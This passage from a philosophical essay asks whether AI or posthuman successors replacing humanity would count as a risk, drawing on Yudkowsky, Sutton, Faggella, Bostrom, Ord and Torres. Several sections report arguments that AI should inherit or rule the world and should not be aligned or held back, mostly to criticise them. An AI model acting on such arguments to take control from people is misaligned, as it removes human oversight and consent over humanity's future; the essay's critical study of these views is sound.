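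He now proposes that people trust a different judge. The AI should act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wanted to be and had grown up further together. It should act only where those wishes agree. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B, and handing him box A would not help him.

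The case of box B is easy because Fred would agree at once if someone explained. Yudkowsky calls this a short distance between a person and his extrapolated wishes. At a medium distance, Fred would find the conclusion obvious only after long education and argument. At a long distance, he would find his own extrapolated wish "blankly incomprehensible". Yudkowsky thinks friends should act on each other's extrapolated wishes only at short distances, because people are bad at predicting these wishes and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

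He suggests that an AI should give much more weight to a distant future self's warning than to its instruction to do something "even if you can't comprehend why". His example is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably is a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake that exists.

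For example, on a foggy mountain path, you lose little by obeying a stranger who shouts "stop", even if he is wrong, but you should find out why before obeying one who shouts "jump". The rule works less well when stopping is also dangerous, as it is for Bostrom's patient, who will die without risky surgery. But when we lose little by waiting, the rule counts against entering an incomprehensible future on a greater mind's recommendation, though it still lets us heed that mind's warnings.

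The proposal meets the condition of a shared aim far better than the 1998 argument did, because the aim comes from us. But the more a self changes, the weaker this match becomes, because a self that has changed enough may approve of things as a result of the change. Bostrom's appeal to Lewis had the same problem. The proposal also includes some checks. If people's wishes prove too chaotic to predict, the young AI is supposed to stop and call a programmer instead of guessing. If people would later be horrified by a rule, the AI is supposed to foresee this and change the rule now. But the AI would run the second check itself, so if it misunderstood human wishes, it might also misjudge how horrified people would be. Yudkowsky said he would trust no design until he saw that it worked.

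He also doubted that a good future had to be incomprehensible. He suggested that if people chose to live in a world run by this method, it would be governed by a few simple background rules, all of which an ordinary person could learn in a reasonable time. He thought this would make life after the Singularity easier to understand than any modern legal system. He left such rules out of the starting design because they were guesses, and humanity might want something else.

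### Incomprehensible but inherited

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) returns to the alien future he had welcomed at eighteen. He still doesn't object to strange beings with aims he couldn't understand and life stories that would mean nothing to him, and he says that a future that goes well looks like this. But he now thinks the future will go well only if its makers inherit human morals in detail, along with the human ways of revising them. Otherwise it will almost certainly be dull and pointless, and nobody today would mourn its loss.

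He supports this with examples of minds that inherit nearly all human values. One lacks only the human dislike of repetition, so it finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it keeps feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. Being intelligent wouldn't lead any of these minds to change, because each would be doing nothing wrong by its own standards.

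This gives us a reason to value a future even if we don't understand it. Someone who knew that a posthuman world had grown out of human concerns, through changes endorsed on the basis of those concerns, could expect it to contain something worthwhile. A reader has a similar reason to look forward to a tenth novel by her favourite author. Step 2 would then be too strong again, because we need to grasp only where the future came from, and we may be able to do that without grasping what is good in it.

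The worry about fragility can also count against Yudkowsky's preferred heirs. People value different things, and anyone's values might change in some important way as they became wiser. If one missing value can ruin the future, it isn't clear why we should trust our own descendants to shape it. Yudkowsky says only some losses would be fatal, but nobody has a list of them. His claim is most convincing for a single all-powerful mind that pursues its goal to the limit. A world with many different minds, none of them in control, would have more chances to preserve a value that any one of them lacked.

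He also thinks that some unfamiliar minds would be less empty of value than a machine that makes only paperclips. He has guessed that evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well dislike repetition, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. A future they made could contain much that we would recognise as good. From our point of view that would be luck, and we would have no similar reason to expect it from a carelessly designed mind.

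### The visitor from the past

Earlier that month, in *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky asked what Benjamin Franklin would make of the twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment, and some things we consider normal would have appalled them. Yudkowsky concludes that a better future ought to shock us too, because it would be better. Fictional utopias are usually dull because writers make them reassuring.

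Yudkowsky tried to invent a better world in which he would feel out of place. He loved the idea of science as public knowledge, so he imagined a world without textbooks, where discussing science in public was as rude as revealing the ending of a film. To his surprise, he began to think this might be an improvement, because people would have the pleasure of discovering things for themselves. Soon he found this world so attractive that it worried him.

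The comparison with Franklin shows that we can't reject a future just because it shocks us, but it doesn't show that shock is a good sign. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs, and thinks most possible changes would make things worse. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible futures are better than the present, and that 9 of those 10 would shock us, as would 900 of the other 990. If we learn only that a future would shock us, the chance that it is better is 9 in 909, or about 1 per cent, which is roughly what it was before we learned this.

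As with Bostrom and Ord's *Australopithecus* tribe, we are judging the change by our own standards, and the citizens of a world tyranny could do the same. Franklin would have more reason to believe us than to believe them, because we could appeal to things he already cared about. We could tell him that far fewer children die and that people can talk to their families across an ocean. He might then accept changes he disliked at first, because he could see how they connected to aims he shared.

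Franklin and the people he would meet have the same emotions and much of the same moral tradition, which is why Vinge expected Mark Twain to enjoy a visit too. A visitor to a future made by other kinds of mind might share neither with its inhabitants. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky's later view better than his earlier one. It gives us some reason to be patient with our own remote descendants, but almost none to be patient with strangers. Even with descendants, Yudkowsky's experiment suggests some caution, because he came to like his invented world partly by spending time in it, and a person can grow fond of a bad idea in the same way.

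### Today's advocates of succession

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI or other posthuman minds to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) called for a new humanism to oppose it. According to Vox, successionists believe that AI is our "rightful heir". They think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them back or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world to AIs even if humans died out.

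In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes this description and objects that it covers too few people. Many who reject AI successionism still want posthumans to replace our biological species, so long as they are transformed versions of ourselves. In the earlier *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) discusses the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel eventually said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres compares this hope with the aims of twentieth-century eugenicists.

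Public statements of the view can be hard to interpret. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The post gives no reason to count the spread of superintelligence as a success.

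The claim that AIs will be our moral superiors can mean two different things. It may mean that they will know what is good, in which case they could be wrong, and we should ask for evidence that they are right. Or it may mean that whatever they value is good because they value it. Then if they spent eternity counting blades of grass, that would be the best possible future, and calling it good would mean only that the AIs in charge valued it. Plato's Socrates asked the same question about the gods: do they love what is pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it? Asking advocates what a bad succession would look like is one way to find out which claim they are making.

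### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research company Emerj and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, is one of the most active advocates of AI succession. He thinks a successor must be worthy, and has written that a worthy one would exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, published by Nonzero (2026), covers the traits of a worthy successor, whether it matters that an AI is sentient, and which kinds of succession to avoid.

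The word "subsequently" needs a defence. Yudkowsky's paperclip-making machine would be more capable than all of humanity and better at surviving, yet few people would say that moral value followed. If Faggella replies that such a machine is not worthy, he has to say what makes a successor worthy, if not capability and survival.

How much a being matters morally is also separate from how well it judges moral questions. A newborn baby matters enormously, though nobody asks her to settle a moral question, and a judge can give excellent rulings without mattering more than anyone else in the courtroom. Even if a successor's life were worth more than all of ours, it wouldn't follow that it would be right to give up our lives for it, or that we should let it decide moral questions, which depends on whether it judges well.

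In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) criticizes this outlook, which he once shared. He understands Faggella's central idea, "potentia", as something like the spark of life, and describes Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro finds the case compelling in some respects, because he sees no scientific reason why humans must always remain superior to machines. But knowing which beings will be more adaptable or powerful isn't enough to know which future is better, since few people would hand the world to bacteria even though bacteria are extremely good at surviving.

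The astronomer Martin Rees offers a test that people can at least understand, stated in the title Faggella gave their interview, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. If consciousness is what matters, we can value a future for having it without imagining what that consciousness is like. Checking would be difficult, since a machine might describe experiences it didn't have. Consciousness also isn't enough by itself, because the mind that replays one experience forever could be conscious throughout. And humans are already conscious, so the test can explain why a successor's life would be worth something but not why ours should end to make room for it.

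### Sutton's defence of succession

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who received the Turing Award in 2025, argues mainly from inevitability. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect succession by AI or by humans whom AI has augmented:

- No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
- Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
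- They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four but pointed out that they allow a wide range of futures. Sutton agreed that some would be bad, so he doesn't hold that whatever the successors value is good. But he encouraged people to think positively about the change, which he described as a great success for the human effort to understand ourselves and as one of the four great stages of the universe, after dust gave rise to stars and planets gave rise to life. He said that evolution copies living things without anyone understanding them, whereas people will understand the minds they design.

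If Sutton is right about the last point, the future may be easier to understand than Vinge feared, at least for the designers. But he also expects AIs to design further AIs, and we can understand how a mind works without knowing whether its life is worth living. We can't judge that by the grandeur of the change either. An exploding star is a major event in a galaxy's history, but people living nearby would have no reason to welcome it.

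Sutton also argues from humility. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton, in a 2023 talk, called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools. In the interview with Patel, he warned against feeling entitled to a good future merely because we were here first. He also doubted that there are universal values everyone can agree on.

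That doubt separates him from Yudkowsky in 1998, who deferred to superintelligences because he thought they would discover the true good. If there are no universal values, AIs have no better claim than we do to know what is best. We might still share the world with them out of humility, as people do when they tolerate neighbours whose religion they reject, but humility gives us no reason to prefer the AIs' future to our own.

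Sutton compared AIs to children and said we can choose whether to see them as offspring and feel proud or as strangers and feel horrified. Patel replied that kinship alone isn't much comfort. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be alarmed at giving them power. He added that a Russian unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Patel suggested doing for AIs what parents do for children, which is to give them good values, such as honesty and an unwillingness to cause harm, without planning their lives.

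In a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton takes the comparison further by asking whether a parent would want a button that could turn off a child who did wrong. When the essay's writer asked whether he would be at peace if AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his answer by saying he didn't think there was anything "sacred about human DNA". But people rarely object to a massacre because of the victims' DNA. Parents can do without a button partly because children inherit human feelings and start out weak, and because the police can step in if a child becomes dangerous. A designed mind might have none of these safeguards.

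Sutton accepted one further safeguard, telling Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This would be a real check, since people could refuse a future they had no reason to value. But it fits badly with his claim that succession is inevitable. If the most intelligent beings will gain power whatever anyone wants, people can choose only how they feel about the result. The title of Faggella's interview with Sutton, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, expresses a similar thought. Sutton also pointed out to Patel that most people have no say over who controls nuclear weapons, but few of them would consider that a reason to have even less say.

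### Handing over to wiser machines

The research organisation Forethought has published the modern argument closest to Yudkowsky's from 1998, a case for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs. According to this argument, AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people, much better at making decisions, and better able to handle the hard choices of a very fast transition. The AIs should consider moral arguments explicitly and sometimes change their priorities because of them. On this view, handing control to such AIs would be much better than keeping humans in control or fixing today's values in place.

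This is the claim that greater minds will know what is good. It improves on the 1998 argument because it doesn't depend on virtue appearing by itself in any sufficiently clever mind. People would have to build AIs that cared about moral reasons. Before anyone handed anything over to them, these AIs could begin to earn a track record by giving advice on questions that people could still examine for themselves.

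An AI successor could improve on our values only if it could change its priorities, but it might then follow a series of plausible arguments to priorities we would hate. Yudkowsky says in *Value is Fragile* that changing human morals for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and that this criterion exists only in human brains. If he is right, the AI would need to have inherited both our values and our sense of what counts as a good argument for revising them. We could test this on conclusions we are able to follow. For the rest, we would be trusting the AI to reason equally well.

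Critics also object to losing control, even to a benevolent judge. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting someone at a large AI company who calmly expected a superintelligence to rule humanity. This person didn't prefer that outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo argues that even optimistic visions leave little room for people to determine their own future. If choosing how to live is part of a good life, a judge that always chose correctly for us would still take away something valuable. A judge that knew what was good would presumably know this too, and leave many decisions to us. But someone would have to be able to distinguish such a judge from one that merely found us convenient to manage.

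Handing control to AI is different from succession, because humans could go on living under the AI's rule. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calls support for such a handover "handoverism" and cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community holds this view. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denied in late 2026 that he or his company supports it. Williams doubts the denial because of what Amodei and other leaders of the company have written, and adds that the general public strongly opposes a handover. This opposition matters for deference, because people who choose to trust an AI's judgment can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

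### Explanation by metaphor

Trust would matter less if greater minds could explain themselves to us. Chu (2014), in *What Is the Singularity?*, thinks they could. Most people can't grasp quantum mechanics or explain how a smartphone works, but they make sense of such things by comparing them with something familiar. If we can describe nuclear power to hunter-gatherers, he argues, advanced posthumans should be able to describe their world to us. He expects his "cosmic beings" to be better at finding metaphors than he is.

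A metaphor can convey something true and still leave out something important. Someone might tell a hunter-gatherer that a nuclear power station is a fire that burns for years without wood. He would understand why people wanted one, but he would hear nothing about radioactive waste, and he couldn't discover the omission by thinking harder about fires. The speaker decides which features he hears about by choosing the metaphor. To judge whether the metaphor is fair, he must either know about the power station already or trust the speaker.

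So metaphor doesn't remove the need for deference, but it can make deference more reasonable. If several greater minds with different interests described the same world to us, we could compare their accounts. If a metaphor led us to expect something we could later observe, we could check whether it had misled us.

Chu puts the evolution of the universe ahead of human happiness, so his cosmic beings are unlikely to share an aim with humans. He supposes that they could keep humans alive for far less than it costs us to keep a goldfish, and would explain the new reality to them. Those humans might understand their situation quite well, but their explanation would come from minds with other priorities.

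## Whether such a transition is a risk to the human species

The argument concludes that a transition is "a risk to us" if it may destroy what we value for a result we cannot value. The simplest reading is that it puts our species at risk. A transition poses a species risk if it may end or displace *Homo sapiens*, whatever comes afterwards. A displaced species survives but no longer controls its own future, as gorillas survive only in forests that people could cut down. Calling something a "species risk" doesn't imply that losing the species would be bad. The main writers on human extinction don't define it as a technical term, and most of the terms they do define already include a judgment about what would be bad to lose.

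### Bostrom's existential risks

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted the possible disasters into four groups:

- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster.
- In a crunch, human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
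- In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arises, but it is a very narrow part of what is possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises and then changes "gradually but irrevocably" until the things we value have disappeared, or nearly so.

Bostrom's category of "crunches" shows how much existential risk, as he defines it, differs from risk to the human species. Suppose people cured most diseases, kept the peace and lived on Earth for another hundred million years, but permanently closed off every way of becoming posthuman. Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential disaster, even though *Homo sapiens* would have done very well.

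Whimpers come closest to what critics of a transition fear, since nobody has to die in one. Bostrom gives the example of posthumans racing to colonise space, where selection favours those that use everything they have to send out more probes. He warns that the process might be impossible to stop once it begins, so choices made soon could decide whether it happens.

Bostrom judges a whimper by the things we value but a shriek by what is "desirable", and he admits that nobody can identify shrieks without knowing what is desirable. Many people now alive would like to become posthuman, and he leaves open whether a desirable future has to include as many of them as possible. If it does, even a smooth transition eighty years from now, which might otherwise be a triumph, would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would probably have died by then.

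His later definition, which Convergence Analysis quotes in a post, explicitly refers to the loss of "potential for desirable future development". He didn't define the risk in terms of *Homo sapiens* because he saw no grounds for thinking that what matters to us depends on belonging to one biological species. He wrote that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer have children with people like us.

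### Ord and humanity's potential

Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a 2019 talk, he said that extinction is only one way this could happen. Civilisation might also collapse and never recover, or a totalitarian regime might rule the world indefinitely. Each of these outcomes would permanently close off nearly all of humanity's possible futures.

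Ord doesn't restrict humanity to one species either. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral arguments, so if they vanished, nothing we know of would push the world towards what is best or just. Ord's idea of humanity is narrower than Bostrom's because it requires moral agency. It would exclude the clever but amoral posthumans that Raus worried about, even though they would be intelligent life from Earth.

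In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk, Ord looks forward to "heights of flourishing unimaginable today". The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes his hope for flourishing "far beyond our current comprehension" and his remark that he loves humanity for its capacity to flourish, "not because we are Homo sapiens". But if the best part of our potential is beyond our comprehension, we may be unable to tell whether a given future fulfils or wastes it.

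Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then take as long as it needs to compare possible futures, and only afterwards try to achieve the best one. He calls the period of comparison the long reflection. This plan might help, and it counts strongly against rushing into a transition. However, if the people reflecting stayed much as we are, they might never understand the best futures. If they enhanced themselves until they did, part of the transition would have happened before anyone had decided whether it was a good idea.

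### Torres's kinds of extinction

Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argues that people can agree to prevent human extinction and mean quite different things by it. Torres distinguishes at least six kinds, three of which matter here:

- Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever.
- Final extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever and leaves no successors.
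- Normative extinction occurs if we have successors but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

Suppose an AI killed everyone and then did nothing but make paperclips. This would be terminal extinction, because our species would be gone, but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. Most people would also call it normative extinction, because they think our successors ought to do something better than make paperclips.

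Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that someone who accepts this definition could oppose "human extinction" while working to replace our species. The paper *‘Humanity’* notes that the scientific definition of a human covers every member of the genus *Homo*. If engineers created a new species of *Homo* and ours then died out, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct but humans would still exist.

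Torres concludes that many transhumanists see our species as only a springboard to the next stage of evolution. This is a fair warning about slogans but too harsh a criticism of Bostrom and Ord, because defining one kind of disaster doesn't imply that nothing else matters. Bostrom asks whether a desirable future has to include the people now alive, but leaves the question open. Ord's reasons to prevent a catastrophe include the harm to living people and the loss of every cathedral and poem that earlier generations left us.

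Torres, who doesn't hold that our species has to survive, separates Going Extinct, the process by which we disappear, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only if the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early. On a further-loss view, our absence is also bad because of the happiness, science or art it prevents. Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to reproduce "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but Torres would see nothing bad in the result if everyone freely decided not to have children.

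### Five outcomes

The table applies these definitions to five ways a transition might turn out. Successors are "opaque" if we can't assess their lives.

| Outcome | Existential catastrophe (Bostrom) | Existential catastrophe (Ord) | Terminal extinction (Torres) | Final extinction (Torres) | Species ended or displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No successors: everyone dies and nothing replaces us | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
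| (b) Good successors: they replace us and live well by our standards | Probably not | Not if they are moral agents | Yes | No | Yes |
| (c) Opaque successors: they replace us | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| (d) Coexistence: humans live on beside opaque successors | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | Only if humans lose control of their future |
| (e) Gradual change: humans slowly become opaque successors | A whimper if what we value disappears, otherwise unclear | Unclear | Yes, at no clear moment | No | Yes, at no clear moment |

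The definitions all give the same result for a world without successors and differ most on replacement. If good successors replace us, *Homo sapiens* has ended, but Bostrom and Ord could regard the outcome as a great success. Bostrom's verdict is only "probably not" because he raises the question of whether a desirable future has to include people now alive. If it does, and the successors arrive after those people have died, even this outcome is a shriek.

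Gradual change is a hard case because a species can end without anyone dying of it. Suppose each generation makes one enhancement, and people can have children together only if they are fewer than ten enhancements apart. By this test, parents and children always belong to the same species, but the twentieth generation could not have children with us. *Homo sapiens* would have disappeared, although no generation was the last. An equivalence theorist would find nothing bad in this if nobody suffered or died early. Bostrom would call it a "whimper" if love and friendship had disappeared, and might call it progress if they had deepened.

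Humans who coexist with posthumans would avoid extinction but may still be displaced. Torres suggests that posthumans might keep "legacy humans" in pens like sheep, or in their homes like dogs. Even if these humans live well, it is unclear whether the transition would be an existential catastrophe, because most of the future's value might depend on what the posthumans do.

### Why potential can't classify opaque successors

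An acorn can grow into an oak or be eaten by a pig. We say that only the oak fulfils the acorn's potential because we have already decided which result counts as success. We judge humanity's potential the same way. Humans could fill the galaxy with happy people or with torture chambers, but Ord doesn't count the torture chambers as part of the potential he wants to protect. We therefore need to know whether opaque successors' lives are good before we can say whether they fulfil our potential or destroy it.

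As with Roden's posthumans, it is unclear whose standard we should use to judge the outcome. If we use our own, a wonderful future that we can't recognise as wonderful counts as a failure, but if we use the successors', almost any contented successors count as a success.

Torres describes a world exactly like ours, with the same concerts, poems and football matches, except that nobody in it has conscious experience. Many people would say this world is worthless. If consciousness is necessary for value and we can't tell whether our successors have it, we might be unable to tell a flourishing civilisation from a disaster no better than final extinction, even by watching them.

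Terminal extinction is much easier to identify, because we only have to check whether any *Homo sapiens* are left, without judging whether their absence is bad. Normative extinction requires that judgment, so it is as hard to apply to opaque successors as Ord's definition.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that creating the successors can be a risk even if it turns out well. Bostrom counts something as a risk if, given what we know, there is some probability that it will go badly. When physicists tested the first atomic bomb, some worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because nobody could be certain at the time. By this standard, creating the successors is an existential risk if we can't rule out that their lives would be worthless.

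This is a good answer, but it applies to refusing as well. Suppose we think there is a 30 per cent chance that opaque successors' lives would be worthless and a 70 per cent chance that they would be enormously better than ours. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 30 per cent if they replace us and 70 per cent if we refuse forever, because refusing would give up nearly all of our potential if their lives would have been better. On these invented numbers, staying human is the greater existential risk, although replacement is certain to end our species. Waiting is different from refusing, since a crunch has to be permanent. People who waited would still face the other dangers of the period, and Ord puts the total existential risk over the coming century at about one in six.

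### What replacement would take from us

Samuel Scheffler, whose account of valuing Callard uses, thinks valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. In a passage Torres quotes, he says that if humans went extinct, we would lose all human singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Good successors might keep many of these. Opaque successors might have something as valuable as friendship, but we have no reason to expect it to be friendship. For people attached to particular things, and not only to value in general, this is a loss even if the successors are better off than we are.

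The loss could begin before anyone was replaced. Scheffler thinks that if people knew extinction was coming soon, many would become despondent and detached from what gives their lives value. For example, a woman who has spent thirty years compiling a dictionary of a dying language might wonder who it was for if she learned that there would be no more humans after her grandchildren's time. She would take some comfort in successors who loved languages, but much less in successors she could know nothing about.

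Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear war, thought that extinction would kill the dead a second time, because nobody would remember them. Successors could prevent this by keeping our records and caring about what was in them. But if they stored every human diary without understanding why anyone kept one, they would have our records without remembering us in the sense that concerned Anders.

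Replacement would also be irreversible. Bostrom points out that we can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, because we would have no chance to learn from the error. If humans hand the world to successors whose lives turn out to be dreadful, no humans will be left to discover this, and the successors may be unable or unwilling to change.

Children now alive would lose their future as humans without having consented to it, as would most adults unless somebody found a way to ask them. Not every large change requires consent. Nobody voted for the invention of writing, for example, but later generations could argue about it and change how they used it, whereas replacement would leave no later generation of humans to do the same.

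The usual definitions of existential risk may hide this problem. *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp's chapter on the field, describes what they call a techno-utopian approach. It holds that a future of maximal technology could contain enormous value, partly because posthuman ways of living could be more fulfilling. Failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe, which we would have an overwhelming duty to prevent. Someone can accept that human extinction would be terrible without accepting any of this. If experts describe avoiding a crunch simply as "reducing existential risk", such a person may support a policy whose aim she rejects.

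### Whether the species is what matters

A species boundary is a strange thing to care about for its own sake, and this is the first step in the case against counting opaque replacement as a risk. If geneticists found that the people of one remote valley could no longer have children with anyone else, those people would be a separate species by one common definition, but nobody would think their lives mattered less. And if a drug left everyone alive but unable to love anybody or enjoy anything, *Homo sapiens* would survive, but we would have lost almost everything we care about. Bostrom therefore seems right that the biological concept of a species doesn't track what we have reason to value.

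Membership of our species may matter as evidence even where it seems arbitrary as a value. It is fairly good evidence that a being can suffer, love and get bored. A shopper who can't open a tin has a similar reason to read the label, even though she doesn't care about labels. We would have little need for such evidence with good successors whose lives we could examine directly, but we need it most when we can't examine a being's life.

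Refusing change could also mean losing a great deal. Ord writes that preserving humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy", and Bostrom thinks that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Torres quotes both remarks critically, but they have some merit. If people ten thousand years ago had been able to prevent every large change in human life, they might have prevented medicine and music along with war and slavery.

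Some writers add that the posthuman future could be very large. Torres reports an estimate that the accessible universe could support at least 10⁵⁸ digital people. Such numbers raise the stakes, but we can't tell from them whether opaque successors would be a good thing. If their lives might on average be wonderful or miserable, a population that large could be an enormous gain or an enormous loss. Ordinary humans could have an immense future too. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if our species survived for another ten million years, with a constant population of five billion and lives of a hundred years, about 500 trillion people would live on Earth over that time.

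The appeal to great goods is also a better argument for coexistence than for replacement. Even if humans stayed on Earth, most of the posthumans who would have marvellous lives could presumably still have them. An advocate of replacement therefore has to explain why humans must go. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues that artificial creatures could have better lives if they had our planet's resources. His argument assumes that we can tell whose lives are better, so it supports replacement by good successors but not by ones we cannot comprehend.

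### Learning to like being replaced

In an essay for IEET, the sociologist Steve Fuller disagrees with Bostrom about the main existential risk. He says the history of technology suggests that it is "adaptive preference formation" rather than annihilation by an alien mind. In his account, people come to want the world they think most likely, because wanting it makes them feel secure. They rearrange their lives around an invention before anyone can calculate its harms and benefits. Later they, or perhaps their children, acquire the values they need to see the change as good.

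Someone who believes that AI will inevitably replace humanity may find it comforting to decide that this would be good, much as the fox who can't reach the grapes decides that they are sour. Sutton considers such a succession inevitable and encourages people to think positively about it, which invites the suspicion that his optimism is a comfort of this kind. But people can have good reasons for welcoming what they can't prevent.

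Fuller's point makes gradual change harder to judge than the table suggests. A whimper would look like a disaster to us, but the people living through it might stop caring about things before they lost them, as with Brennan's small steps. Fuller adds that people who died in the transition, or whose values came from before it, might not agree that it had gone well. If only the survivors judge the transition, it could count as a success just because it changed who was left to judge or what they valued.

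Fuller complains that Bostrom treats risk as a threat and not as an opportunity, and he suggests that a "sapient" mind might do better outside the body of an upright ape. He doesn't conclude that we should prevent such changes. His worry about adaptive preferences can also apply to people who want to stay human, because they have always had to accept ageing and death and may have learned to praise both for that reason. An adaptive preference isn't necessarily mistaken. For example, a man who comes to love radio plays after losing his sight hasn't deceived himself about how good they are.

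One useful check is whether people would keep the preference if they believed they had a choice. Someone who welcomes AI successors because she thinks they are coming anyway might not want them if governments could stop their development. In that case, her approval is mostly resignation and shouldn't count as evidence that the change is good.

### Experiments on how bad extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested how ordinary people judge extinction. In their first study, 78 per cent of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. The later studies used a question adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference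 was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

Someone who thinks mainly about the victims should pick the first difference, because it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who thinks mainly about the lost future should pick the second, because people can recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The researchers said that participants who chose the second difference found extinction uniquely bad.

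The researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to five versions of the question. The first was the standard version, the second replaced humans with zebras, the third made people sterile instead of killing them, and the fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fifth, the utopia version, participants read that if humanity survived, it would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or sadness. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. They also gave the standard and utopia versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

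| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

In the standard version, most members of the public answered as an equivalence theorist might, while nearly all the people focused on existential risk answered like further-loss theorists. But many people seem to change their answer when they think about the future. Among the British participants, a reminder to consider the long-term consequences raised the share who answered like further-loss theorists from 23 to 50 per cent, and telling them that the future would be utopian raised it to 77 per cent. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often neglect the long-term future, but care about its quality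 when someone describes it.

Participants given the utopia version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever, which was not in the reminder. So some of the rise from 50 to 77 per cent may reflect attachment to what already exists rather than the appeal of a better future.

The inhabitants of this utopia are also human, and its benefits, such as the absence of war and much greater happiness, are all easy to understand. The experiment therefore shows that people give weight to a future they can comprehend. It doesn't show that they would give the same weight to flourishing they can't comprehend, or that they would be content for beings who aren't human to enjoy it.

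*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer studies from the United States and China. Between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in three surveys thought extinction within about a century would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it neither. Americans on average ranked extinction sixth among eight issues for society, below health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Their strongest reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to future generations, and the pain of those who died.

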